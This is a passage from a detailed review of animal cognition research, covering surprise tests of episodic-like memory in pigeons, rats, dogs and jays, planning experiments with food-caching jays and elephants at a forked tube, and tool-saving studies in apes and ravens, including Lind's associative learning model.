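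In some tests the outcomes were reversed, so horizontal lines brought food and vertical lines did not. A bird that answered from what usually happens, like the person who says "pizza", would have been wrong. The pigeons were right more than 80% of the time, perhaps because the surprising outcome was easier to remember.

Singer and Zentall (2007) tested whether pigeons could report where they had pecked. The birds learned to choose a red light after pecking on the left and a green light after pecking on the right. Before choosing, they had to peck a triangle in the middle, so they could not stay on the side they had pecked. In another task, they had to choose between vertical and horizontal lines, and the correct lines could be on either side. When the triangle and the coloured lights unexpectedly followed this task, the pigeons reported the correct side just over 71% of the time.

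But the triangle had always come before a question about location, so seeing it may have prompted the birds to remember where they had just pecked. In a follow-up, every trial of the lines task also ended with a peck in the middle, so a shape there no longer signalled a question. The pigeons were then correct just over 62% of the time.

### Food and levers

*Evaluating evidence from animal models of episodic memory* (Crystal, 2021) describes how Crystal, Zhou and Hohmann adapted the idea for rats in a maze with eight arms. A rat foraged in five of the arms, collecting food first from three and then from the other two. The remaining three arms formed a T. The rat went down the stem, found either food or nothing, and then had to turn one way if it had found food and the other way if it had not.

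On the day of a surprise test, each rat foraged in three arms and then had to choose which way to turn at the top of the T. Each rat took the test twice, once after finding food in the foraging arms and once after finding none. A rat that guessed would be right half the time. The rats turned the correct way about as often as in ordinary trials in the T.

Sato (2021), in *Episodic-like memory of rats as retrospective retrieval of incidentally encoded locations*, suggests another explanation. Eating takes time, and its aftereffects, such as a lingering taste, could have guided the rats even if they did not remember the meal.

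A further test by Zhou and colleagues counts against the idea that the rats relied on a taste or its absence. They temporarily inactivated the hippocampus with a local anaesthetic and tested rats that had just found no food. After foraging in three empty arms, the rats could no longer answer the unexpected question better than chance. But they still turned the correct way when they could expect the question, after finding nothing in a single arm that replaced the stem. If they had relied on taste, the anaesthetic should have affected both tests equally. The comparison is not perfect, because the rats had visited three empty arms before the unexpected question but only one before the expected question.

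Sato avoided the problem by testing whether 21 rats remembered which lever they had pressed. In one task, a rat pressed a lever on the left or right, and five seconds later had to press the lever whose coloured light stood for that side. In the other, a tone signalled whether to press a lever that was moving in and out or one that stayed still, on either side. For the surprise test, the coloured lights came on two seconds after the rat had responded to the tone. The rats made 65% of their presses on the correct lever, where chance was 50%. Eight of the rats scored 62% in a version where food or the click of the feeder first drew them away from the levers.

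Sato gave eight such tests in each session, so the later ones can't have surprised the rats much. The rats might also have kept noting each lever's side out of habit after a run of trials that required it. If so, they should have done best soon after such a run, but Sato found no sign of this.

### Actions, cups and people

Claudia Fugazza and her colleagues trained dogs to copy a person's action on command. They then trained the dogs to lie down after each demonstration, so that they would stop expecting to copy it. When the command to imitate came unexpectedly, the dogs could still copy what they had seen, though less well after a longer delay. A dog is unlikely to copy the right action by guessing, because it could do many other things.

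Davies and Clayton cite similar evidence that dogs can recall their own actions and that cats can recall locations. Dolphins recalled where an event had happened and which person had been involved, though nobody had trained them to attend to either. Davies and Clayton add that the dolphins' years of intensive training had probably made their memory more flexible. Zentall also lists wild blue tits and great tits among the animals that have passed such tests.

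*Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) show episodic-like memory through the incidental encoding of information* (Davies, Garcia-Pelegrin and Clayton, 2024) reports an experiment with seven birds. A jay watched an experimenter put a mealworm under one of four cups in a row, and then chose a cup. The cups were identical during training, so the jay needed to remember only the position. For the tests, the researchers gave each cup a different coloured or patterned marker.

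Each jay first had between five and ten ordinary trials with the marked cups. The experimenter then put five mealworms under one cup and sent the bird out of sight for ten minutes. Meanwhile, the experimenter moved the cups to a new place, arranged them in a random order and removed the mealworms, so the markers were the only guide to the right cup. Each jay took three such tests on different days, though one bird did not choose a cup in one of them. Over the 20 choices, the jays picked the right cup significantly more often than the 25% expected by chance.

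The jays might have been memorising the markers all along. To check this, the researchers rearranged the cups behind a screen just before the bird chose, and rewarded it for following the marker. Over five trials each, the jays kept going to the old position and did not learn to use the markers. This suggests that they prioritised position, but it does not show that they had ignored the markers. The researchers acknowledge that the birds probably expected some kind of test after watching someone hide food, but the birds could not have expected a long delay or a test in which position was useless.

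### The third odour from the end

The most demanding surprise test uses the order of several events. In *Replay of incidentally encoded episodic memories in the rat*, Sheridan, Lang and colleagues (2024) gave rats lists of 4 to 11 odours, presented one at a time on plastic lids covering food. The rats then moved to a different arena and had to choose between two odours from the list. The correct one was always the third from the end. The rats could not tell when a list would end, so they could not identify the correct odour when they encountered it.

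The same rats learned to forage in an eight-arm maze with unscented lids. They collected food from four open arms, left the maze, and later returned to find food in the other four. After roughly 160 daily training sessions on the two tasks, each rat took the surprise test. The lids in the first four arms were scented for the first time, and the rat then had to choose between two of the four odours instead of going back to the maze. All nine rats chose the odour that was third from the end.

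Eight of the rats took a second surprise test after more training, with a 15-minute delay, and all eight chose correctly. In *Replay of incidentally encoded novel odors in the rat*, Sheridan, Bonner and Crystal (2024) then tested seven of the rats with odours they had never met in training, such as blue cheese, soy sauce and tutti-frutti, and all seven chose correctly.

| Surprise test | Correct | Earlier surprise tests per rat | Probability that every rat would guess correctly |
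|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 9 of 9 | None | 1 in 512 |
| 15-minute delay | 8 of 8 | One | 1 in 256 |
| New odours, no delay | 7 of 7 | Two | 1 in 128 |

The rats could not have found the right lid by smelling the reward, because both cups contained the same amount of chocolate. In the wrong cup, a metal grate kept all of it out of reach.

A rat that does not know the order might still do better than chance by always choosing the older of the two odours. In a list of four, the third odour from the end is the second one the rat meets, and the wrong choice is the first, third or fourth. A rat using this strategy would be right two times out of three, and nine such rats would all be right about 2.6% of the time. But training should have discouraged the strategy. In the longer lists, most of the wrong odours were older than the right one, so choosing the newer odour would usually have been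 right. In the maze, a rat that always chose the newer odour would have been right only one time in three.

Of the 15 rats that began training, only the nine faster learners took the surprise test. The other six were still learning the list task when these nine had finished. The nine scored higher on the test than they had in training. The researchers suggest that the scented lids were memorable because they were new in the maze, that choosing their own route helped the rats, and that earlier lists interfered less. The maze list was also as short as any the rats had met in training.

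### How surprising was the test?

The rats had spent months learning that scented lids were followed by a test on the order of the odours. When they found such lids in the maze, they may have started tracking the odours from habit. If so, the result is weaker evidence that rats can recall events they had no reason to memorise.

Sheridan, Lang and colleagues tried to rule this out with another test on seven of the rats. Each rat met one list of odours in its usual arena and then a second list in an arena it had never seen. It then had to choose between two odours, each the third from the end of its list. The researchers reasoned that a rat that tracked odours everywhere would choose the one from the second list, which was third from the end overall. All seven chose the one from the first list.

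This result is hard to interpret. The rats may not have tracked the second list, or they may have tracked both and chosen the one from the arena they associated with the test. Sheridan, Lang and colleagues themselves suggest that the rats stored the second list incidentally but preferred the first because of this association. If the association explains the preference, the rats could also have tracked both lists deliberately. The test is therefore weak evidence that the rats were not tracking odours from habit in the maze.

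The experiment with new odours rules out a habit triggered by particular familiar smells, but not a habit of tracking any scented lid. Sheridan, Bonner and Crystal rely on the earlier two-list test to rule out the second habit, so the same doubt applies. A stronger experiment would first teach rats that odours in the maze never matter, and then test the rats on them. Sheridan, Lang and colleagues suggest something similar for future work.

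Another difficulty is that repeated testing can turn incidental learning into intentional learning, as Kunčická, Krajčovič and colleagues (2024) warn in *Neuroscientist's Behavioral Toolbox for Studying Episodic-Like Memory*. They cite an experiment in which children and great apes remembered information better when they knew it might be useful later. An animal's first surprise test therefore provides the best evidence, and later tests are useful mainly if they change something, such as the delay.

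Sheridan, Bonner and Crystal reply that two earlier tests are unlikely to have taught their rats much, because the rats learned slowly and had taken those tests an average of about eight months before. In the jay experiment, the birds' performance did not change detectably over the three tests, but with only 20 choices in all, the researchers could have missed a modest change.

### Familiarity and recollection

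A person can find a face familiar without recalling when or where they saw it, whereas recollection brings back details of the occasion. Familiarity fades with time, so an animal could judge how long ago an event happened by how familiar it seems, without recollecting it. Zentall accepts that familiarity may have contributed to the pigeons' answers.

One way to separate the two is to set up a choice in which relying on familiarity gives the wrong answer. Crystal describes such an experiment, in which rats got food for choosing odours that were new to the arena they were in. Suppose a rat met turmeric but not coffee in the first arena, then turmeric followed by coffee in the second. Back in the first arena, it had to choose between the two odours. Coffee was correct because the rat had not yet met it there. But the rat had smelled coffee more recently, so if it avoided the more familiar odour,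 it would choose turmeric. The rats chose correctly more often than chance, even with 32 odours and 15 switches between arenas.

The list task raises a similar problem, because the rats might have learned roughly how faded the memory of the correct odour should be. In *Replay of Episodic Memories in the Rat*, Panoz-Brown and colleagues (2018) used an earlier version in which the correct odour was second or fourth from the end, depending on the arena where the rat made its choice. *Transitional gradation and the distinction between episodic and semantic memory*, an outside account of the experiment, reports that the rats' accuracy was above 80%.

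To test whether the rats were judging odours by age, Panoz-Brown and colleagues doubled the time between odours. Suppose the odours normally come a minute apart and the rat chooses a minute after the last one. The second odour from the end is then two minutes old. If both gaps double, the last odour is two minutes old and the second from the end is four. A rat that judged by age would choose the last odour, but the rats still chose the correct one more often than chance. This is good evidence that they used order in the trained task. The researchers did not repeat this check on the surprise test.

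A later study, Indiana University's *What do rats remember?* (2026), also tested whether rats could keep two lists apart. The rats could pick the third odour from the end of either list, even when the same two odours appeared in both. They still succeeded when the researchers mixed the lists together and added a 30-minute break. The rats had trained for this, so the test was not a surprise, but the results make it less likely that they remember order through a simple sense of familiarity.

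In 2004, Norbert Fortin and colleagues used another method, measuring how rats' recognition changed as they became more cautious. The rats smelled 10 odours and, half an hour later, had to tell them from 10 new ones. The researchers varied the effort and reward for each answer to make the rats more or less willing to treat an odour as old. A rat that relied only on familiarity should steadily lose correct recognitions as it became more cautious, while one that also recollected some odours should keep recognising those however cautious it became. Healthy rats seemed to use both processes, but rats with hippocampal damage seemed to rely on familiarity alone. Some memory researchers, including John Wixted, interpret such results differently.

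### Short delays

Sato's rats had to remember for only two seconds which lever they had pressed, and the pigeons' delays were also short. An animal might manage this by keeping a fading trace of what it had just done. Zentall replies that people also use episodic memory over short periods. Someone who can't find their keys at the front door may retrace their steps and remember that a phone call distracted them.

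The example shows that a recent event can be remembered episodically, but not that the pigeons remembered one that way. The delays of 10 minutes for the jays and 15 for the rats are more informative because they are much longer than short-term memory usually lasts, which Kunčická and colleagues put at tens of seconds at most.

A rat might still have kept a running record of the last three odours, dropping the oldest each time it smelled a new one. Sheridan, Lang and colleagues argue against this explanation, partly because a rat would have to keep refreshing the record and new information should disrupt it. In earlier experiments from the same laboratory, rats could still answer after an hour and after smelling other odours. Suppressing activity in the hippocampus also impaired their memory for the list but not their ability to tell old odours from new ones.

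### Unprepared answers without recollection

Crystal reports that Zentall thought answering an unexpected question after incidental encoding requires episodic memory. This goes too far, because people also pick up facts without trying to. Someone who walks past a shop may notice that it closes on Wednesdays. Weeks later, they may be able to answer a friend's unexpected question about when it closes from semantic memory, without remembering the sign or the walk.

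The jays may have done something similar. On the updating account, a bird only had to store "mealworms under the striped cup". The surprise test shows that the bird stored more than its training required, but it doesn't show that the bird stored this as part of a past event.

The list of odours is harder to explain this way, because the order in which a rat met four smells makes no difference to where food is now. Sheridan, Lang and colleagues think that the rats searched through their memories in order, which they call replay, though they do not claim that this is the same as hippocampal replay, a pattern of brain activity. But a rat could instead have stored each odour with a label for its position, and so have known the order as a fact. The rats' choices show that they had information about order, but not whether they got it by searching through remembered events.

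Surprise questions could also test whether an animal stores the details of an event as a single memory, as trained questions did with pigeons. An experimenter would teach the animal two ways of reporting and then ask about two incidental details of the same event. The second question might be less surprising, but by then the animal could not store anything more about the event. If the animal tended to remember both details or neither, the experimenter would still have to check that it had not paid more attention on some occasions than on others.

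## Preparing for a need that is not yet felt

A person who is full after dinner can still buy food for breakfast. According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, which Suddendorf and Corballis discussed in their 1997 paper, no other animal can prepare for a need it does not currently have. The hypothesis attributes food storing and migration to instinct or to what the animal wants at that moment, so it can accommodate a well-fed squirrel burying nuts. A counterexample would be an animal that has learned what it will want later and prepares for it while wanting something else.

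Tulving proposed a different test, based on an Estonian children's story. A girl dreams that she is at a party where the guests are eating chocolate pudding, but she can't have any because she hasn't brought a spoon. The next night she takes a spoon to bed. According to *Time in mind*, an animal passes the spoon test if it uses what it learned from a particular past event to prepare for a need that will arise in another place. Habit is a poor explanation for her taking the spoon, because nothing in her bedroom has ever been linked with pudding.

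An animal could pass either test without passing the other. The girl may already want pudding when she fetches the spoon, so her behaviour would not be evidence against the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. An animal that learned over many trials to store food it did not currently want would be evidence against the hypothesis, but it would not pass the spoon test. Passing the spoon test would not establish that an animal recalled the past event, because it might know only the relevant fact, just as the girl might know only that there are no spoons at the party.

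Most attempts at a spoon test for animals involve saving tools, as in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020). Research on the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis has relied more on birds that store food.

### Two breakfast rooms

In 2007 Caroline Raby and her colleagues at Cambridge tested whether scrub jays would store food where they had learned they would be hungry. Eight jays lived in cages with a middle room and a room at each end. On six mornings, after a night without food, each bird spent two hours shut in an end room. It spent three mornings in one room, where it always got breakfast, and three in the other, where it never did. In the evenings the birds ate powdered pine nuts, which they could not store.

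On the last evening, the researchers unexpectedly gave the birds whole pine nuts and put trays of sand in both end rooms. The jays stored an average of 16.3 nuts in the room without breakfast and 5.4 in the other. A difference that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. According to *Time in mind*, the birds were not hungry when they stored the nuts. They had never been able to store food in these rooms during the experiment, so they could not have learned from earlier results which room was better for storing it.

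But the birds may have linked one room with hunger, as Yong (2008) explains in *Bird-brained jays can plan for the future*. A jay's urge to store food depends on its appetite. Clayton, Emery and Dickinson (2006), in *The Prospective Cognition of Food Caching and Recovery by Western Scrub-Jays*, report that after eating their fill of one food, jays store less of every food, and especially less of that one. If the room where a jay had gone without breakfast made it feel hungry again, it might have stored more there because of its present hunger.

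Raby's second experiment removed this difference between the rooms. The birds got breakfast every morning, peanuts in one room and dog kibble in the other. When they could store both foods one evening, they put more of each in the room that had lacked it. Neither room should have made them hungrier than the other, so a link between a room and hunger doesn't explain the result.

### A tendency to spread food

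The psychologist Sara Shettleworth suggested that jays may have a built-in tendency to store each food where they have not found that food before. This would explain both experiments without assuming that the jays thought about the next morning. The tendency could also be useful in the wild, because a thief that raids only one type of food would be less likely to find all of it. In *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future*, Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021) cite wild American crows that carried walnuts as far as 2 km from the trees before burying them.

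In Raby's experiments, the food a room had lacked in the past was also the food it would lack the next morning, so spreading and planning led to the same behaviour. Amodio and colleagues separated the two explanations by using three rooms and changing the food. Each jay visited one room a day for nine days, in a fixed rotation, while the food alternated daily between powdered peanuts and powdered macadamia nuts. Later on the ninth day, the bird could store whole nuts of both kinds in all three rooms. The table shows one version of the schedule.

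| Room | Food on past visits | Food due on next visit | A bird that plans should store | A bird that spreads food should store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (days 1, 4, 7) | Peanuts, macadamias, peanuts | Macadamias | Peanuts | Macadamias |
| Second (days 2, 5, 8) | Macadamias, peanuts, macadamias | Peanuts | Macadamias | Peanuts |
| Third (days 3, 6, 9) | Peanuts, macadamias, peanuts | Macadamias | Peanuts | Macadamias |

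The six jays that completed the experiment followed neither pattern. Their choices mostly reflected which nuts each bird liked to store, whatever the room, though one bird stored nothing and another stored only a single nut. In a second experiment, the birds found either one kind of food or an empty bowl each morning. The researchers compared several statistical models of where the birds then stored food. The model in which the room made no difference had a probability of 72%, compared with 16% for spreading and 0.2% for planning.

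This is weak evidence against planning, because the task was much harder than Raby's. A bird had to combine a three-day cycle of rooms with a two-day cycle of food after only three 15-minute visits to each room. Amodio and colleagues acknowledge that with six birds and one test each, they could have missed any effect that wasn't very large. The result counts somewhat more against the idea of spreading, since a bird that spreads food only has to keep track of where it has found each kind, but the same limits apply.

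Martin, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *No evidence for future planning in Canada jays (Perisoreus canadensis)*, followed Raby's procedure more closely, with six wild-caught Canada jays. These birds did the opposite of the scrub jays and stored food where it was usually available. Their behaviour fits neither planning nor a tendency to put food where there has been none. They may have learned to treat one room as a good place for food and so stored more there.

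Canada jays depend on stored food to survive the winter and feed their young, so a lack of interest in storing does not explain the failure. *Food Caching Decisions in Canada Jays (Perisoreus canadensis)* found that captive birds chose storage sites in conifers, which help preserve food, and took precautions against thieves. They seem to store food well without being able to plan for a shortage the next morning. The experiment does not show that Raby's result was wrong, because scrub jays might plan even if Canada jays do not. A repeat with scrub jays, which Amodio and colleagues call for, would test that result more directly.

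### Full of one food, storing it anyway

Raby's birds stored food for a time when they would be hungrier. Other experiments gave jays a reason to store the food they were tired of. After eating a lot of one food, a bird wants less of it but still wants other foods, an effect researchers call specific satiety.

In 2007, Sérgio Correia and his colleagues tested whether scrub jays prepare for a need they do not yet feel. They fed the birds their fill of one food and then let them store both that food and another. Before returning the stores, they fed some of the birds their fill of the second food, so that these birds would now want the first food, which they had been tired of when storing. The researchers reported that, after experiencing this once, these birds changed what they stored in favour of the food they would want later. According to *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals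 and Intelligent Machines*, Suddendorf and Corballis objected that the birds did not prefer to store the food that would become more desirable.

The birds might also have learned a simple rule about which food was worth storing. Lucy Cheke raises this possibility in *Clever Eurasian jays plan for the future* (2011), a news report on the experiment she and Clayton designed to rule it out. They gave four Eurasian jays two boxes of different colours for storing peanuts and raisins. The birds got one box back after eating their fill of raisins and the other after eating their fill of peanuts. The best plan was to put peanuts in the first box and raisins in the second, whatever the bird wanted at the time, so a rule like "peanuts store well" would not have been enough to choose correctly. In *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) overcome their current desires* (2011), Cheke and Clayton report that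 the birds stored the appropriate food for each occasion even when this conflicted with what they wanted at the time.

This is good evidence that present appetite does not fully control what jays store, but learning could still explain their choices. Suppose a jay that is tired of raisins opens a box and finds peanuts. If it remembers putting them there, the pleasure of finding them could strengthen its tendency to put peanuts in that box. It would then do so again, even when full of peanuts and without thinking about the next recovery. Amodio and colleagues call this the Mnemonic Association Hypothesis. It requires the bird to remember storing the food, but all the useful learning happens when the bird recovers it. Clayton and colleagues found that jays also store less of a food if it has always spoiled or been stolen by the time they return for it, which the same process could explain.

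According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, animals act only on instinct and present desire, so a jay that learned from its earlier stores would be a counterexample even if it had no foresight. Such learning can't explain the results of Raby's experiments, because those birds had no earlier stores to learn from. A tendency to spread food would explain those results but not the results of the satiety experiments. A sceptic therefore needs two mechanisms to explain what foresight would explain alone, though jays could easily have both mechanisms.

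An experimenter could combine the two designs to rule out both explanations, a reward for earlier storing and a tendency to spread food. A jay would first learn which food it would be tired of whenever it visited a particular box, without ever storing or finding food there. If it then stored the food it would still want there at its first opportunity, neither explanation would account for its choice.

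An animal may prepare successfully with little idea of when it will need the food. In *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)*, the birds stored about as much food in trays they would get back after an hour as in those they would get back after 25 or 49 hours. They may not have cared about the delay, or may not have represented it. Scrub jays also store food when recovering it brings no reward, and will store stones if they have nothing better, so the amount they store is weak evidence of what they expect.

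Theft gives jays another reason to prepare. Scrub jays that have stolen from other birds tend to move their own stores if another bird watched them hide the food. *Time in mind* reports that they later moved between 28 and 44% of the items hidden in view of another bird, but only 6 to 8% of those hidden in private. They may expect the watcher to come back and steal the food, or being watched might give former thieves an urge to hide it again, without any expectation of a particular theft.

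Few other species have had comparable tests. Davies and Clayton report that squirrel monkeys passed a test of the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, while rats and rhesus macaques appear to have failed.

### One reward, two exits

A jay in Raby's first experiment had to prepare only for waking in the room without breakfast, because the other room would provide food. Sometimes two outcomes are possible and both require preparation. Jonathan Redshaw and Thomas Suddendorf tested this kind of preparation in 2016 with a tube shaped like an upside-down Y. An experimenter drops a reward in at the top, and it falls out of one of two exits at the bottom. A participant who can't tell which exit the reward will fall from should put a hand under each.

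*Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?* (Hope, Dittakul and colleagues, 2025) summarises results from children and apes tested with a two-exit tube. After watching how the tube worked, four-year-old children covered both exits straight away and kept doing so, while two-year-olds usually covered only one. None of the three chimpanzees and five orangutans covered both on the first trial. Two chimpanzees and one orangutan did so later, one of the chimpanzees in 34 of 84 trials.

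The first trial matters most because an animal can learn to cover both exits without thinking about alternatives. A hand under one exit catches the reward about half the time, but a hand under each should always catch it. If an animal happens to cover both, the extra rewards will make it more likely to do so again. An animal that covers both before it has caught anything can't have learned to do so this way. It may have thought the reward could come out on the left or the right.

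Even an animal that reaches for both exits may simply have learned, from seeing food come out of each, that food appears there. It may not understand that only one exit will deliver food this time. To check, researchers can test whether it prepares for both outcomes only when it can't tell which will happen.

Engelmann and colleagues compared how chimpanzees acted when an outcome was uncertain and when it was predictable. A rock fell through a tube onto one of two trays of food, and the food on that tray would slide away to a human competitor unless the chimpanzee steadied the tray. The chimpanzees were more likely to steady both trays under a forked tube than under a straight one, where they could tell which tray the rock would hit. In another experiment, chimpanzees could pull ropes attached to two boxes, and they pulled both more often when they did not know which box contained food. This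 showed that they were sensitive to uncertainty about where the food already was, which may not require thinking about the future. Redshaw and Suddendorf have criticised the reasoning and results of the tray experiment.

More recent work with the original task also suggests that some apes do better than the first results implied. Hope and colleagues cite unpublished research by Warren and colleagues in which 4 of 21 chimpanzees covered both exits on the first trial, and three covered both in all 18 trials.

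Failure is hard to interpret too. Using both hands at once can be awkward for primates, and an animal that understands the problem may not think of doing so. Three-year-old children usually cover one exit, but in one study they did about as well as four-year-olds after someone showed them how to cover one exit and how to cover both.

### Elephants at the forked tube

Hope and colleagues gave the task to 12 Asian elephants in Thailand. An elephant could cover both exits by putting the tip of its trunk under one and curling the rest under the other. The experimenter dropped a piece of apple or sugar cane only after the elephant had chosen a position, and food that the elephant missed rolled out of reach. Most of the elephants had about 180 trials alone and 180 with a partner.

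Eight elephants covered both exits at least once, but only one, Nammei, did so regularly. She first covered both after 205 trials. In the 192 trials she did alone from then on, she covered both exits 89 times and got the food 61.5% of the time, significantly more than the 50% expected from covering one exit.

Nammei's late start suggests trial and error, and her posture may explain how she found the solution. She naturally curled her trunk, but she usually put the tip under the left exit, so the curl was beside the tube and could catch nothing. She first covered both exits during a trial with a partner, whose presence may have made her stand further to the right. With the tip under the right exit, the curl was under the left one. She could have discovered the method by accident and repeated it because it brought more food.

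The other elephants may have understood the problem but seen little reason to cover both exits. When Nammei covered both and the food fell on the curled side, she caught it only 20 times out of 42. Even if she had never missed on the other side, covering both exits would have brought her food about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for covering only one. The extra food would have been a few small pieces of apple, and an elephant may eat 250 kg of food a day. The elephants also switched sides less as the trials went on. They may have realised they could not predict the exit, or just settled on a favourite side.

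Two elephants could also have prepared for both outcomes by taking one exit each, without either considering more than one possibility. Pairs covered both exits in 35% of trials, and one elephant got the food in 60%. The elephants did not share the food, and sometimes both tried to cover the same exit. Chimpanzees tested in pairs by Warren and colleagues took one exit each in only 12 of 684 trials.

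## Saving tools for later: planning or learned value

An ape that carries off a tool it cannot use yet may be thinking of when it will need it, or it may simply want the tool because using it has brought food before. Instinct is always a possible explanation in research on food storing, since jays hide food in the wild. It is less likely to explain why a raven saves a tool or something to trade, because ravens do not habitually use tools and nobody has seen wild ones barter. But an experimenter first has to teach the animal what the object is for, which makes learning a more likely explanation than it is for food storing.

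### The ape and raven experiments

Mulcahy and Call (2006), in *Apes save tools for future use*, tested bonobos and orangutans. They taught each ape to get food from an apparatus with a tool, such as a tube that it had to insert. They then blocked the apparatus and let the ape choose from a set of tools. Live Science's *In the Tool Shed, Apes Plan Ahead* reports that the set had two suitable tools and six unsuitable ones, so a random pick would be right 25% of the time. The ape went to a waiting room while the researchers cleared away whatever it had left behind. An hour later it could return to the apparatus, but it got the food only if it had taken a suitable tool and brought it back.

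According to Science News' *Mental Leap*, six apes had 16 trials each and succeeded in 7 on average, with individual scores from 2 to 15. An orangutan called Dokana scored highest. When the researchers extended the wait to 14 hours, Dokana returned with the right tool in 7 of 11 trials, and Scientific American reports that a bonobo called Kuno did so in 8 of 12. In a third experiment, the apes needed a hook to reach a bottle, and they succeeded even though they could not see the apparatus when they chose a tool.

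A fourth experiment tested whether habit or a liking for tools could explain why apes carry them. An ape that came back with the hook received its reward without having to use the hook. Two of the four apes never brought it, and the other two seldom did. This suggests that the apes in the earlier experiments carried tools to use them.

*Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (Kabadayi and Osvath, 2017) adapted the procedure for five hand-raised ravens, four of which took part in each of two versions. In one version, the birds learned to open a box by dropping in a stone. In the other, they learned over 35 trials to trade a bottle cap, the token, to a person for food. They also handled other objects that never brought food.

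The next day, each raven in the tool version saw the box with food inside but had no stone. The researchers took the box away while the bird watched. An hour later, in a different place, they offered the bird a tray with the stone and three useless objects. They brought the box back 15 minutes after the bird chose. The token version was similar, except that the bird chose from three trays in a row and could trade up to three tokens. Later tests lengthened the wait to 17 hours or added a small piece of food to the tray. The bird could eat this food immediately instead of taking the stone or token, but the food from the box or the person was larger and more attractive.

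| Test, in the order the birds took them | Chance | Chose the stone | Chose the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-minute wait | 25% | 89% | 99% |
| 15-minute wait, food on the tray | 20% | 74% | 73% |
| 17-hour wait | 25% | 94% | 100% |
| No wait, food on the tray | 20% | 100% | 100% |

The ravens did not always use what they had chosen. In the first test they traded about 78% of the tokens they took. One female worked out how to open the box without a stone, so the researchers left her out of the later tool tests.

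Kabadayi and Osvath put most weight on the first trials, when the birds could not yet have formed a habit during the test. Across the two versions there were eight first trials, and the birds chose the useful object in all eight and later used it in six.

### How a tool becomes worth having

But a habit could have formed before the test. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated both experiments with a model based on conditioned reinforcement, in which something neutral that reliably precedes a reward becomes rewarding itself. For example, a rabbit that has often heard a click just before getting food will learn to do things that produce only the click.

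The model applies whenever an animal perceives a situation S, performs a behaviour B and finds itself in a new situation S′. It then changes two stored values:

Δv(S,B) = a[u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S,B)]

Δw(S) = b[u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

Here Δ means "the change in". The two stored values are v(S,B), the estimated value of performing B in situation S, and w(S), the value that S itself has acquired through conditioned reinforcement. The new situation, S′, has an inborn value u(S′), which is high for food and zero for a stone or a box, and a learned value w(S′). The learning rates a and b, both between 0 and 1, set how much each experience changes the stored values.

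The animal chooses between behaviours with the probability

P(B in S) = exp(βv(S,B)) / Σ exp(βv(S,B′))

where the sum covers every behaviour B′ available in S. If β is 0, the animal chooses at random, and the larger β is, the more reliably it chooses the behaviour with the highest value.

In this example, an animal takes a tool, comes to the apparatus, uses the tool and gets food. Lind set both learning rates to 0.2, β to 1, the value of the food to 6 and the starting value of every behaviour to 1. The example also assumes that w starts at 0 for the tool and the apparatus, and it ignores a small cost that the model attaches to each action. On the first trial, taking the tool leads to an apparatus that is not yet worth anything, so the value of taking it falls to 1 + 0.2(0 − 1) = 0.8. Using the tool then brings food, which raises the value of the apparatus to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. On the second trial,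 the apparatus is already worth 1.2, so the value of taking the tool rises to 0.8 + 0.2(1.2 − 0.8) = 0.88.

| Rewarded trials so far | Using the tool (v) | Apparatus (w) | Taking the tool (v) | Tool (w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 2.80 | 2.16 | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 3.44 | 2.93 | 1.14 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 3.95 | 3.54 | 1.49 | 1.08 |

Meanwhile, each time the animal picks up a useless object and gets nothing, the value of doing so shrinks by a fifth. After five such experiences, the number Lind assumed for the ravens, it has fallen from 1 to 0.33. If the animal now has to choose between the tool and three useless objects, the probability that it takes the tool is

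e^1.49 / (e^1.49 + 3e^0.33) ≈ 0.52

which is twice the chance level. The animal has not yet taken a single test, and nothing in the calculation refers to a later occasion. After 35 rewarded trials, as in the token training, the value of taking the object would be almost 6 and the probability of choosing it about 99%. The real ravens took the token in 143 of 144 choices in the first test.

Without the second equation, the apparatus never acquires value, so taking the tool never leads to anything with learned value. After four rewarded trials, the value of taking the tool would have fallen to 0.41, and the animal would choose it only about 27% of the time. An experiment that rules out this simpler kind of learning therefore does not rule out learning in general.

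### Simulated and real choices

Lind ran 500 simulated animals through each experiment, using the same learning settings throughout. Both the simulated apes and the simulated ravens chose the useful object well above chance, and the ravens did better than the apes, as the real ones had. In the model, the ravens did better because they had more training and had learned that the other objects were useless, which the apes could not learn before their tests. Like the real apes, the simulated apes improved over the first two experiments and got worse when the hook replaced the tube. During the tests, every correct choice that led to food further raised the object's value.

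The simulation underestimated how often the ravens chose the stone. Lind suggests that the real birds had an advantage because they had grown up with people, objects and experiments, whereas the simulated birds started with no knowledge. This is plausible, but the model does not show how that experience would help.

The model did worst on the apes' fourth experiment. Apes that no longer needed the tool returned with it in only 2 of 16 trials, fewer than the model predicted. Lind points out that a larger penalty for carrying the tool would reduce the difference, and that it is unclear what apes should do when the link between tool and reward is so loose. But this experiment was the one meant to test whether apes carry tools merely because tools have become valuable, and a penalty chosen afterwards to fit the result does little to answer that question.

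Another problem for the simulation is how the ravens chose between a token and a small piece of food. The simulated birds almost never took the food, but the real ravens took it in 27% of these trials. The real birds never took a useless object, so they were not just being careless. Lind notes that performance dropped more in the real birds than in the simulated ones, but counts the simulated result as a success and concludes that learning can produce self-control, since an animal will usually choose an object that has acquired a higher value than the food. Fish and crabs also learn to pass up poor prey when better prey is common.

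One reason may be that waiting has almost no effect in the model. During a delay, the simulated animal perceives only its background surroundings, and its stored values persist. A token therefore has the same value whether the bird can trade it immediately or in 15 minutes. Adding the discount factor from Brown's two-door example might improve the fit without requiring the bird to imagine the future.

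### Did the ravens expect the box to return?

Hampton (2019) argues in *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids* that the experiment does not demonstrate planning in ravens. Training had linked the chosen objects with food, and there was no evidence that the birds knew about the delay. Hampton compares the ravens with a rat that has learned to press a lever for food.

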